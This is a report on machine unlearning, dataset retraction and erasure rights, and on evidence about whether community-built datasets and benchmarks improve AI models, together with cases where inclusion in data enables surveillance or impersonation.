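Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data, known as the forget set, from a trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it by comparison with retraining. Exact unlearning turns a model trained on all the data into one that is statistically indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The comparison is statistical because training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Approximate unlearning allows a small, stated difference.

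Yoon and colleagues write that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, and that much research called unlearning does something else. Developers may train a model to refuse certain questions, make particular answers less likely or filter its output. Rewording the question, asking it in another language or training the model a little more can often bring the "forgotten" material back. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that current tests cannot ensure that such material is unrecoverable.

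A model might therefore stop quoting the cannery worker's stories but still use dialect words it learned from them. Under the retraining definition, it should keep those words only if a model trained without her recording would have learned them too.

Retraining the model without her recordings is certain to remove their influence. The team could afford to do this before the next release because its speech recognition model is small and was trained on 61 hours of audio. Hardly any developer would retrain a large language model for one speaker.

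A method called SISA reduces the retraining needed after a deletion by dividing the data into shards and training a separate model on each. With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires repeating a twentieth of the training. But 20 requests from randomly scattered contributors would affect about 13 shards on average, so the saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it worse.

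### Retired datasets that stay in use

Withdrawing a whole dataset runs into the same obstacles. Peng and colleagues studied two datasets that their creators had retracted in April 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of ten million photographs of 100,000 people, many of them not celebrities. DukeMTMC contained camera footage of people on the Duke University campus.

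In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset or its derivatives, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times in papers published in 2020. Some of that work may have started before the retractions, but the full totals were probably several times larger. MS-Celeb-1M was still available on two public download sites. Peng and colleagues found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images.

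People using a withdrawn dataset may not have known that they should stop. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, examined six datasets that their builders had withdrawn in whole or in part. Only the builders of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, had publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Microsoft, another of the builders, told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over". HRT Transgender was a list of links to YouTube videos of people undergoing hormone therapy, compiled without their consent. Its web address returned an error with no explanation, and the lead researcher told a reporter that he had stopped giving access three years earlier.

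Evidence since then is mixed. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. However, it searched the web for the dataset's name, which would miss derivatives with other names. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that other websites often redistribute withdrawn face datasets, although leading computer vision conferences now caution against using retracted data.

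Even privacy research uses data from withdrawn datasets. *How Private is Private?* (2026), which compares ways of disguising faces, used a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M and acknowledged that the people pictured had not consented. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) used VGGFace2, which has also been withdrawn, to test a method for making models forget faces.

When a dataset is withdrawn, a corrected version gives its users an alternative. The builders of LAION-5B, a list of five billion links to images with captions, took it offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) records that they released a version without the links to the detected material in August 2024. However, models that developers had already trained on the original cannot be recalled.

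Luccioni and colleagues propose that builders who withdraw a dataset publish a standard report giving their reasons, the risks of continued use, a timeline and a way to appeal. An appeal would matter to a community that still used a dataset that a university wanted to withdraw. They also want permanent identifiers and a central directory, so that reviewers can check a dataset's status before accepting a paper. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* adds that the dataset's page should stay online at the same identifier after the files are removed. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) includes sample reports for withdrawing only the faulty parts of a benchmark.

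### Erasure and preservation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the holder has no other legal ground for keeping the data. A holder that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the erasure request.

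Article 17, which sets out this right, makes an exception for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research and for statistics. It applies only where erasure would probably make that purpose impossible or seriously impair it, and the holder must have safeguards, such as keeping no more personal data than it needs. Erasing one person's data from a dataset of 48 cannery workers would hardly impair research on their dialect, but erasing the data of one of a language's last two speakers might seriously impair research on that language.

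The archiving exception is also narrower than it sounds. The regulation's preamble describes bodies with a legal obligation to acquire and preserve records of lasting public value, such as national archives. A volunteer-run community archive may have no such obligation, and would then have to rely on the research exception or erase the data. A company that called its training corpus an archive would have a weak case. The exception permits an archive to keep the data but doesn't require it to, so an archive can promise contributors a stronger right to withdraw than the law gives them. *Unlearning in LLMs* finds little consensus on how the right applies to language models.

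Complete deletion can destroy evidence. Peng and colleagues quote Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, critics of the image dataset ImageNet, who argued that researchers need to study the datasets behind systems that affect everyday life. The people in the HRT Transgender videos have the best reason to want that dataset gone, but if every copy disappeared, nobody could check the researcher's account of what it contained.

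One compromise is to keep a sealed copy that only approved investigators can open. Archives routinely close sensitive records for decades. But a sealed copy still contains material that somebody has asked to have deleted, so for images of identifiable people it may be better to delete the images and keep the documentation and summary statistics.

### Names, labels and slurs that change

Some corrections are necessary because language changes. ImageNet took its labels from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s. Luccioni and colleagues note that WordNet includes "washwoman" and "chimneysweep" but not "smartphone". ImageNet's builders also judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories for people potentially offensive, and in 2019 they removed more than 600,000 images. Peng and colleagues think language change does not explain these labels, which would already have been considered offensive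 when ImageNet appeared in 2009. They suggest that the problem lasted a decade because the public paid little attention to datasets and academics gained little by criticising them. With a scheduled review every few years, the builders might have found the offensive labels sooner.

Custodians need different rules for the words in a record and the labels that builders attach to it. Removing a slur from a 1930s letter would falsify evidence of how its writer spoke, but a slur in a category name is the builders' own language, so they can replace it and note the change.

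Datasets should record when each self-description was given. A woman who called herself "coloured" in 1955 and "Black" in 1985 was right both times, and overwriting her earlier answer would erase the record of how she described herself in 1955.

A trans contributor who changes his name may want the old one removed. If the files identify contributors by number, the custodian only has to change one entry in a private list. The public record of changes should then read "corrected one contributor's details", because listing the change from "Anna" to "Daniel" would expose what he wanted to keep private.

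### Contributors who have died

The cannery speakers were between 58 and 91 years old, so many will die while people are still using the dataset. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, but member states can make their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. Elsewhere, relatives may have no right under data protection law to have a recording removed.

Families and communities differ in what they want done with recordings of people who have died. In Wiikwemkoong, the chief hopes that recordings will protect speakers' legacy long after they die. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, custom restricts the use of a dead person's name or image, sometimes only during a period of mourning. When the restriction is temporary, closing the recording for that period would suit the family better than deleting it, since they may want to hear it later.

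The simplest way to decide what happens to a recording after the speaker's death is to ask the speaker when it is made. A form could let them choose whether the custodian should keep it public, close it for some years, delete it or let a named relative decide. The form should ask separately about imitating their voice, because a family that is glad to hear a grandmother's stories may not want a computer to invent new ones in her voice. If the speaker names nobody and their children disagree, the custodian could keep the recording closed until the children agree.

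## Do datasets made with communities give better models and better tests?

Paying transcribers, supporting ambassadors and keeping a permanent custodian costs far more than scraping a dataset. Some people would accept the cost just because they think communities should have a say in records about themselves. Developers and funders usually also want to know whether participation produces better technology.

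That question covers three claims:

1. Participation improves the data, for example by making the labels more accurate.
2. The improved data make models work better for the group.
3. Benchmarks made with a community reveal failures that other benchmarks miss.

Each claim can be true without the others. A model trained on a huge dataset may average out the dataset's labelling mistakes, so correcting them may change little. A benchmark can expose a fault that nobody knows how to fix.

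### What would a fair comparison look like?

Suppose a company wants to know whether to work with an association of people who stutter. It could pay an agency to record 50 hours of stuttered speech and ask the association to record another 50, then train the same model on each set and test both versions on speakers who are in neither set. If the version trained on the association's recordings made fewer errors, participation would probably be the reason. If the company only compared that version with a model that had never been trained on stuttered speech, it would learn that stuttered speech helps, but not whether it matters who collects it.

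Equal cost would be another fair basis for comparison, besides equal hours. The association might reach speakers whom the agency could not, or might need twice as long to organise the sessions. A comparison at equal cost would count these differences, which would be hidden at equal size.

| Claim | Comparison that would test it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Insiders and outsiders label the same items | Relabelled clips of stuttered English |
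| Better models | The same model learns from equal amounts of data collected with and without participation | Tweets and news articles on LGBTQ+ subjects |
| Better tests | The same models take a community-made test and an existing one | Indian students' stereotypes added to earlier lists |

### Relabelling stuttered speech

People who stutter may repeat a sound or word, prolong a sound, or get stuck in a silent "block". SEP-28k, a widely used English dataset, contains more than 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts. Three trained annotators, who apparently did not stutter, marked each clip for these events and for filler words. Two researchers who stutter, Sridhar and Wu, later reviewed a sample of 2,621 clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them.

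Tang, Li and Wu (2026) report in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* that the relabelling removed 939 marks of stuttering from the original majority-vote labels and added 352. The original annotators had often marked ordinary hesitation, such as a long "um" from someone thinking about an answer. The researcher who relabelled the data listened for a strained voice and changes in breathing, and thought the original annotators had applied rigid rules without intuition.

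This is good evidence for the first claim, because both groups heard the same clips. The sample also favoured clips on which the original annotators had all agreed, so the errors were not confined to hard cases. But the count is accurate only if the new labels are correct, and people who stutter do not always agree. When Tang and colleagues asked people who stutter and speech therapists to annotate longer recordings, the annotators differed over how often a speaker had repeated a sound and whether a vowel was unusually long. Some clips in Sep-28k are also too short for anyone to tell "um" from "I'm".

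The relabelling did not involve training a model on each version, so it does not test the second claim. It also shows the value of insiders' knowledge more than the value of participation, because a company could hire annotators who stutter and get the same labels without giving those annotators a say in anything else.

### StammerTalk and Mandarin speech recognition

StammerTalk, a grassroots community of Chinese speakers who stutter, worked with outside researchers to collect AS-70, the first dataset of stuttered Mandarin. *Our Collective Voices* reports that the dataset contains 50 hours of conversation and spoken commands from 72 people.

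People who stutter were more involved in some stages than in others. The organisers included speech researchers who stutter, but *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* points out that they designed the project without the other speakers. Professional annotators who do not stutter labelled the recordings, and a researcher who stutters checked their work.

In *Learning from Real Stuttering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AS-70 to fine-tune ten speech recognition models, which means training finished models further on a smaller dataset. They also trained the models on artificial stuttering from two speech synthesisers. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct transcript. The table gives results for four of the models, with a range where the two synthesisers led to different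 scores.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Synthetic stuttering only | Real recordings only | Real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-CTC | 29.0% | 15.6–18.8% | 10.2% | 8.6–8.8% |
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 21.1% | 6.1–6.7% | 5.6% | 5.3–5.4% |
| SenseVoice | 13.1% | 4.2–4.3% | 4.1% | 4.0–4.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 12.3% | 3.6–3.9% | 3.5% | 3.4–3.5% |

The real recordings cut errors by 58% to 78% in all ten models. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the share of stuttered passages transcribed perfectly rose from 21% to 93%. Some of that improvement may come from a change in transcription style. Most speech datasets leave repeated words out of their transcripts, so models learn to omit them, which counts as an error if the reference transcript includes them. Many people who stutter want the option of an exact transcript, but someone dictating an email might prefer one without the repetitions.

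Scores on AS-70 also depend on how researchers divide the recordings into training and test sets. Different speakers read some of the same commands, so a model can learn a command in training and then recognise it in the test. The organisers of a 2024 competition divided the dataset again to prevent this, according to *Findings of the 2024 Mandarin Stuttering Event Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024). Scores from the original division may be too good.

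Lu and colleagues tested whether the amount of training mattered more than its content. Training Whisper-Small on the real recordings twice gave an error rate of 8.8%, while adding synthetic stuttered speech to them reduced it to between 7.7% and 8.3%. In another test, training the model on an existing collection of fluent Mandarin and then on AS-70 gave an error rate of 9.1%. Replacing the fluent sentences with synthetic stuttered versions lowered the rate to between 7.9% and 8.5%. The model therefore needed examples of stuttering, and more Mandarin alone did not help.

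These controls distinguish the effect of stuttered speech from that of fluent speech, but they do not show whether community participation improved the results more than ordinary collection would have. A hospital or an agency with 50 hours of similar recordings might have produced the same improvement. StammerTalk's clearest contribution is the recordings themselves, since nobody else had published any stuttered speech in Mandarin.

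### When synthetic speech is almost as good

The synthetic speech results appear to be a reason not to collect more recordings. When Lu and colleagues used the better of their two synthesisers, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B trained only on artificial stuttering scored within 0.1 percentage points of the same model trained on real recordings. Across all ten models and both synthesisers, training on synthetic speech gave worse results than training on real speech in 19 of 20 comparisons and equal results in the other, but several of the gaps were tiny.

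However, both synthesisers were trained on AS-70 to produce stuttered speech. They also generated speech from its transcripts, which marked each repetition or block where a real speaker had produced it. Lu and colleagues therefore depended on the 72 contributors for both the training data and the transcripts.

The more realistic use for synthetic speech is to enlarge a real dataset. Adding speech from one synthesiser, CosyVoice2, to the real recordings improved all ten models. Adding speech from another, MaskGCT, made three of them slightly worse, although its output was closer to the real recordings. Lu and colleagues suggest that CosyVoice2 helped more because its speech was more varied, but they have not established this. They also did not test adding another 50 hours of real speech, so a community deciding whether to organise a second recording campaign cannot tell from this study how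 much that would help.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose licence treats it as a guardian of recordings, ran a ten-day campaign in 2018 in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing roughly 300 hours of labelled speech. In 2024 Nvidia, whose chips and software Te Hiku used, reported that the broadcaster's system transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy and mixed Māori-English speech with 82% accuracy.

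Those figures show that the system worked, but not that participation made it more accurate than another method would have. To test that, somebody would need to train the same model on 300 hours collected by an outsider and compare the results. The two percentages also came from a supplier with an interest in the project's success.

Participation probably helped mainly by increasing the amount of data. Te Hiku had broadcast in Māori for decades, and many people who recorded phrases for it might have ignored a request from a foreign technology company. If so, it makes little sense to separate the effect of participation from the effect of more data in a neglected language, because Te Hiku got the data through participation. The distinction matters more for a language whose recordings a company could easily buy.

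### Masakhane's machine translation

Masakhane is a network of researchers and volunteers across Africa that began with machine translation. Hall and colleagues cite it, along with Aya, as proof that bottom-up projects can produce large datasets. Its early translation work is a poor test of that idea because the training text came from elsewhere. In 2020 its members published systems for more than 30 African languages. Speakers of the languages built the systems and judged some of the translations, but they trained many of the systems on JW300, a collection of texts scraped from the Jehovah's Witnesses website.

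In 2022 a second Masakhane project, led by David Adelani, released new translations of news articles in 16 African languages, usually a few thousand sentences per language. Fine-tuning a large multilingual model on these small sets improved news translation more than relying on much larger collections of religious text.

The new sentences differed from the old ones in subject and quality. A model trained mostly on religious tracts will translate an election report poorly, so a few thousand news sentences translated by a commercial agency might have helped just as much. The experiment supports careful human translation in the right subject, whether or not the translators have any influence over the project.

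Large companies have also made progress with little community participation. Meta's NLLB-200, released in 2022, covers 55 African languages. It learned mainly from sentence pairs that software matched across the web, with smaller sets from paid translators. This approach requires enough published text in a language, so it cannot replace recording for languages that are mostly spoken.

### Text by LGBTQ+ people and text about them

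The WinoQueer project comes closest to comparing equal amounts of training data. *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), an early paper from the project, stated the case for involving communities as a testable prediction that models would improve more from text queer people had written about themselves than from mainstream news about them.

In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) first built a benchmark to measure the improvement. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and drew 182 phrases from the answers. They put these phrases into templates to create 45,540 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person or group, and the other applies the same words to straight or cisgender people.

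A language model assigns a probability to each word. For each sentence, Felkner and colleagues added up the logarithms of the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share:

score(S) = 100 × Σ log P(shared word | context)

The context is the rest of the sentence for some models and only the preceding words for others. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyping sentence gets the higher score. A model that favours neither version scores 50.

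To test the prediction, the team fine-tuned each of 16 models separately on two datasets of about 4.1 million sentences each. One contained news articles about LGBTQ+ issues, and the other tweets with hashtags such as the names of awareness days. The average bias score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 after training on news and to 49.5 after training on tweets.

The paper reports average falls of 10.28 and 17.98 points, but its entry for one model, OPT-350m, does not match that model's scores. Recalculating from the scores before and after training gives 9.27 and 16.97. The larger problem is that a lower score is not always better. Half the models trained on tweets ended up below 50, meaning they attached the stereotypes to straight and cisgender people more often. The average distance from 50 was 16.5 points before training, 9.2 after training on news and 7.5 after training on tweets. Tweets brought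 10 of the 16 models closer to 50 than news did.

The prediction therefore held, but by a small margin. Training on news also raised the bias score of BLOOM-560m by 8.8 points and, on average, increased bias against asexual people.

The experiment also did not test participation, because the team scraped the tweets by hashtag without involving the people who wrote them. Some of those people were probably allies or spammers. Tweets differ from articles in length, tone and subject, so a better comparison would use the same kind of text from both groups, such as blog posts by queer and straight writers on the same events.

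### Does WinoQueer find bias that other tests miss?

All 20 models that Felkner and colleagues tested scored above 50 on WinoQueer, with an average of 66.5. Group averages ranged from 60.0 for sentences using "queer" to 75.9 for those about asexual people. CrowS-Pairs, an earlier benchmark, treats being LGBTQ+ as a single attribute, so it could not have shown that difference.

This makes WinoQueer more detailed, but testing the third claim directly would also require running CrowS-Pairs on the same 20 models and looking for ones that pass it but fail WinoQueer. The scores also come from old models, which date from 2022 or earlier and have at most 7.1 billion parameters. Researchers cannot simply repeat the test on today's leading systems, because WinoQueer's scoring method needs the probability of every word, which most companies do not reveal for their best models.

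The respondents were mostly American and all spoke English, and older people and people of colour were underrepresented. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still repeat stereotypes that harm gay men in Lagos, for example.

### Replacing community annotators with GPT-3.5

Extracting stereotypes from survey answers is slow and distressing, particularly for annotators who belong to the group. In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo could do it instead. They used the WinoQueer survey and a new survey of 203 Jewish people, from which human annotators had built a similar benchmark, WinoSemitism. They gave the model the same answers and even told it how many stereotypes the annotators had found in each.

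For WinoQueer, 38% of the model's phrases were correct and another 22% needed only grammatical changes. Another 31% were invented, often from common stereotypes, and 6% reversed the meaning. Some lesbians had written about men harassing them in the street, and the model turned their accounts into claims that lesbians harass others. Such reversals made up 29% of its phrases for answers about lesbians.

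The team then built benchmarks from the model's phrases and compared the resulting bias scores with those from the human versions. Models' scores on the two versions of WinoQueer were only weakly related (R² = 0.14, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly). The relationship was much stronger for WinoSemitism, at 0.73.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is now an old model, and a current one would probably make far fewer mistakes. The experiment also included no human annotators from outside the community, so it does not show that annotators must belong to the community. A careful straight reader would have noticed who was harassing whom. The lasting lesson is that automatic measures of similarity could not reliably catch the reversed sentences, which closely resembled the correct ones.

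### Stereotypes from Indian students

The best evidence for the third claim comes from India, because the researchers had existing tests to compare with. For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023) surveyed students at public universities in four regions. Each student received 1,000 rupees and wrote down 5 to 15 stereotypes they knew, rather than choosing from a list. The 655 valid responses produced SPICE, a dataset of more than 2,000 stereotypes.

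Two earlier datasets started from researchers' lists or a language model's suggestions, which annotators then checked. Together they covered 27 Indian identities, and SPICE added about 500. For 17 regional identities that appeared in both SPICE and the earlier datasets, SPICE added more than 140 stereotypes to the 33 already recorded. Some concerned combinations of identities that the earlier datasets had missed, such as Muslim women or Kashmiri Pandits.

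Dev and colleagues tested four language models with pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake". The first sentence gives no reason to believe the second, so the researchers counted it as a stereotype when a model predicted that the second followed from the first. On regional stereotypes, the models made this mistake on 6.2% to 9.1% of pairs from the earlier datasets. After the researchers added pairs from SPICE, the range rose to between 10.7% and 16.0%. XLNet's rate rose the most, from 7.5% to 16.0%.

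These are percentages, so a longer list would not raise them by itself, and the models must have failed more often on the new pairs than on the old ones. But the researchers used only SPICE pairs from among the 500 most frequently submitted, and stereotypes that many students know are probably common in the models' training text too. A better comparison would take an equal number of equally familiar stereotypes from each dataset and include random pairings, to show how often the models make the same mistake when no stereotype is involved. All four models are from 2019 or 2020, so the percentages describe long-outdated technology.

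The open-ended question is probably what helped here. Students could name an identity that no researcher had thought of, while annotators of the earlier datasets could only accept or reject a suggestion. The students otherwise had a small role, since Dev and colleagues designed the survey and decided how to use the answers.

The students were also not representative of India. Almost all were between 18 and 24, and they wrote in English. About 6% said they belonged to the Scheduled Castes, the official term for Dalit communities, which make up about 17% of the population. The survey did not reach the north-east, so students elsewhere supplied the stereotypes about its people. Asking outsiders is a reasonable way to record prejudice, but it cannot show which stereotypes most harm the people they describe.

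### Image models and African food

Magomere and colleagues used the volunteers' entries in World Wide Dishes to test three image generators. They asked for pictures of 30 dishes from each of five African countries and a set of dishes from the United States. Reviewers from each country then judged whether the pictures showed the right food, and the table gives the percentage that did.

| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
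|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.9 | 83.2 | 41.6 |
| South Africa | 31.9 | 54.1 | 16.4 |
| Kenya | 22.8 | 39.3 | 16.2 |
| Algeria | 5.1 | 28.8 | 9.5 |
| Nigeria | 18.0 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| Cameroon | 19.0 | 14.6 | 3.0 |

These image models came out in 2022 and 2023, and current ones may do much better. They often produced a generic stew for dishes they could not depict, and showed African food in rough clay bowls whatever the recipe. Nigerian reviewers called 31.5% of the pictures disturbing, compared with 3.1% for American reviewers. The team also found that text models tended to be less accurate about African dishes than about others.

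The gap between countries is too large to be due to chance, but part of it may reflect how famous the dishes are. The researchers added dishes to the American list to balance its regions, and many American dishes appear on menus and websites around the world. Each country also had its own reviewers, who may have applied different standards.

This test involved participation in both the choice of dishes and the reviews. Many of the dishes volunteers chose are missing from World Cuisines, the Wikipedia-based collection, but it is still uncertain whether these additions exposed extra failures. Comparing the models' scores on those dishes with their scores on dishes found in both collections would show whether they did.

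The evidence for local reviewers is stronger because Magomere and colleagues also tried automatic methods. When they asked a model what the plates were made of, its most common answer for every continent was "ceramic", which does not distinguish a rustic clay bowl from a modern dinner plate. Another method measured how closely each picture matched words such as "cheap" and "greasy". It gave bad results for both Africa and North America, although American reviewers had found little wrong with the pictures of their food. A developer who relied on these tools would have missed the clay bowls and might have concluded that American dishes were depicted as badly as African ones.

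### Where models stand in 2026

General speech recognition has improved, but it has not solved the problem for people who stutter. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Whisper-Large-v3, from 2023, made errors in 21.1% of characters before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from 2026, in 12.3%. Fine-tuning on 50 hours of community recordings still cut the newer model's errors by more than two thirds. These results are for models that anyone can download, and the best commercial services may perform differently.

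For some groups, researchers have too few recordings even to measure the problem. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* describes a study that compared speech recognition for men, women and people who had chosen "other" as their gender. No model did best for the third group, but that group contained only 8 to 86 speakers per language, too few for a firm conclusion.

Image generators also still depict disabled people poorly. In a study by Choksi and colleagues, two disability experts reviewed pictures that an off-the-shelf generator made from 662 prompts covering about ten kinds of disability. Pictures of people with dwarfism and of blind or partially sighted people had more defects than the rest. The paper gives no rates, so the size of the gap is unclear.

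Global PIQA, released in late 2025, is a broader test of language models. For it, 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote questions by hand about everyday practical knowledge in 116 language varieties. More than half of the questions in its main part refer to local food, customs or other cultural details. The leading models of the time did well on average, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some languages with little digital text. Guessing gives 50% on this test. Developers have since replaced those models, so the gap may now be smaller.

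Other weaknesses are not measured at all. Al Ghussin and colleagues found no cultural benchmark for most of the Caribbean topics they checked, so a new frontier model's published results would not show how well it handles those topics.

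## When is it safer to stay out of a dataset?

Most of the projects described so far try to include more people in the data, because developers rarely notice faults that affect people missing from it. But records of a group can also help someone identify, imitate or target its members.

### Recognising Uyghur faces

In 2018, researchers in China and Australia published a study of how to tell ethnic groups apart by their faces. They photographed 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China, 100 each from the Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean minorities. Coda Story reports that they took more than 7,000 pictures. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that a student's ethnicity could be identified with 78% accuracy from the most useful part of the face, which includes the eyes, nose and mouth.

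Curtin University in Perth, where one of the researchers had worked, found in 2021 that he had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethical approval. The consent form described the research as non-commercial but did not mention identifying ethnic groups. In 2019, the publisher, Wiley, had defended the study on the grounds that developers had designed face recognition using mostly white subjects, and that the research "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". This is a common argument for diverse datasets, but Wiley used it to defend a method for sorting people by ethnicity. Wiley later published a warning about the study's data, which it updated in an *Expression of Concern* (2024).

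Chinese police were already using similar technology. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* summarises a 2019 *New York Times* investigation, which found that one system had checked 500,000 times in a month whether residents were Uyghur. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such software since 2018.

IPVM does not trace any police system to the students' photographs, although Needham reports for Reuters that the study mentioned public security and border control as uses for face recognition. The police also had other sources, since Chinese identity cards carry the holder's photograph and ethnicity. If the students had refused, they would have kept their faces out of one dataset, but the police would probably still have had their software.

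### Monitoring small languages

A language that computers handle badly is harder to monitor. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese government is funding language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean so that it can monitor and control what people say in those languages. DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough for this, because companies have little reason to invest in such small markets. The lack of good models gave speakers some protection until the state decided to pay for better ones.

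A state-backed laboratory at Minzu University of China wants to apply the same methods to countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. If a Uyghur group in Istanbul published a large collection of speech to help build a dictation app, the Chinese state could use it too.

Staying out would also have a drawback, because the same technology has everyday uses. In 2025, DeepSeek launched a government service platform for the border city of Khorgos that can answer people in Uyghur and Kazakh. If Uyghur speakers published nothing, they might have no dictation app while the state went on building its own tools. Ryan and colleagues rely heavily on official documents and the laboratories' own descriptions, which are good evidence of what the government wants but weaker evidence of how well the monitoring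 works.

### Guessing who is gay

The best-known attempt to infer sexual orientation from faces is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. They used photographs from a dating site where users had said which sex they were looking for. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, their program picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Critics replied that it may have learned differences in grooming, glasses and camera angle.

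A program that predicts sexual orientation from photographs can do harm even if it is often wrong. In a town of 1,000 people, 50 of them gay, a program that correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people would flag 45 gay residents and 95 straight ones as gay. About two thirds of the people under suspicion would be straight. The gay residents flagged could include people who had never used a dating site, because a program trained on some people's photographs can also classify other people's.

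### Fake influencers with Down syndrome

404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* describes a network of Instagram accounts that took videos from human creators and altered their faces to make them appear to have Down syndrome. Some of the accounts linked to sites selling sexual content. CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* reports more than 30 accounts impersonating people with Down syndrome on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. One had more than 100,000 followers and claimed to raise money for the National Down Syndrome Society, which did not know the person behind it. Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for the society, had spent years gaining 24,000 followers.

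The problem extends beyond Down syndrome. Capital Business' *Instagram investigating AI profiles ‘fetishising’ disabled people* (2026) reports that Meta began an investigation after the BBC sent it dozens of profiles, some showing sexualised women with missing limbs or in wheelchairs. The fakes can also be inaccurate. NDTV's *Now AI Being Used To Make 'Fetishised' Images Of Women With Disabilities* mentions an AI-generated woman with albinism who drives without glasses, although many people with the condition have poor eyesight.

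Better photographs could correct image generators' mistakes about disability, but they would also make the fakes more convincing. The impostors seem to have worked mostly from videos and posts that were already public, though, so a disability organisation that withheld its 400 photographs, like those in the study by Choksi and colleagues, would barely hinder them. It would also lose a chance to show how its members want to be seen.

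### A framework for recording queer speech

*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* proposes questions that queer people could discuss before anyone records them. It starts with the gender label that most speech datasets list for each speaker, which researchers seldom consider as sensitive as sexual orientation or disability. The label reveals little about most men and women, but a speaker who answers "non-binary" has told every user of the dataset that they are queer.

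Removing the label from a recording may not protect the speaker, because a voice can identify a person. Queer people's voices may also change with hormone therapy or voice coaching, and some queer people speak differently around each other. An old recording could therefore reveal a past that the speaker now keeps private.

The framework has four phases. The last column of the table gives an example of a difficulty that each could raise.

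| Phase | Questions | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Whom will the project serve? Who might be left out, and why? | "Queer" covers people who may share neither a language nor the same level of danger |
| Project formulation | What kind of speech will the project collect? Will the data be public? What uses are allowed? Who will store and maintain the data, and how? | Interviews about queer life would help test moderation software, but they record intimate details |
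| Modes of participation | How will members work together? What roles can they take? How will the project acknowledge them? | Crediting a speaker as an author could out them |
| Personal autonomy | Which decisions need the group's agreement, and which can each person make alone? | One person's choice can affect everybody else |

The phases are meant to overlap, and a later decision can reopen an earlier one. If the group decides to record only Portuguese, for example, it has to reconsider whom the project serves.

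The paper proposes this but does not test it by building a dataset. It also leaves the last question open, although a group is probably most likely to disagree on that one. Distrust could be another obstacle. The paper cites interviews in which trans and non-binary users of voice assistants said they distrusted AI developers and disliked the thought of being visible to them. All four authors are affiliated with Meta's AI research laboratory.

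### Why people who stutter chose to publish

Researchers who work with speech affected by neurological disorders recommend strict security. Members of StammerTalk instead wanted their recordings of stuttered Mandarin made public. Anyone who identified as a person who stutters could take part. In a survey afterwards, both speakers and researchers said they felt empowered.

The two groups face different risks. Many people who stutter cannot hide it in conversation, so a recording may reveal little that their colleagues don't already know. A queer speaker may be out to friends but not to an employer or parents, and gay sex is a crime in dozens of countries. The stuttering community could also see a clear benefit in contributing, because speech recognition often failed them and there was no public data to improve it.

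However, the people who joined StammerTalk's project had already agreed to be recorded. People who conceal their stutter by avoiding difficult words may well have stayed away, in which case the survey could not include them. Some queer people would also welcome publicity. According to the framework, a public dataset could help its contributors to be "out and proud", but it could also make the community easier to target.

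### The case for refusal

In this report, refusal means a community's decision not to be recorded or not to let its records be used. Indigenous scholars have defended it as a way to exercise authority. In the 2014 essay "R-Words: Refusing Research", Eve Tuck, who is Unangax̂, and K. Wayne Yang argue that researchers tend to invite oppressed people to speak only about their pain. They add that universities have not earned the right to some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be what a community needs. The Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson practised refusal as a researcher by choosing not to publish some of what she learned in her own community.

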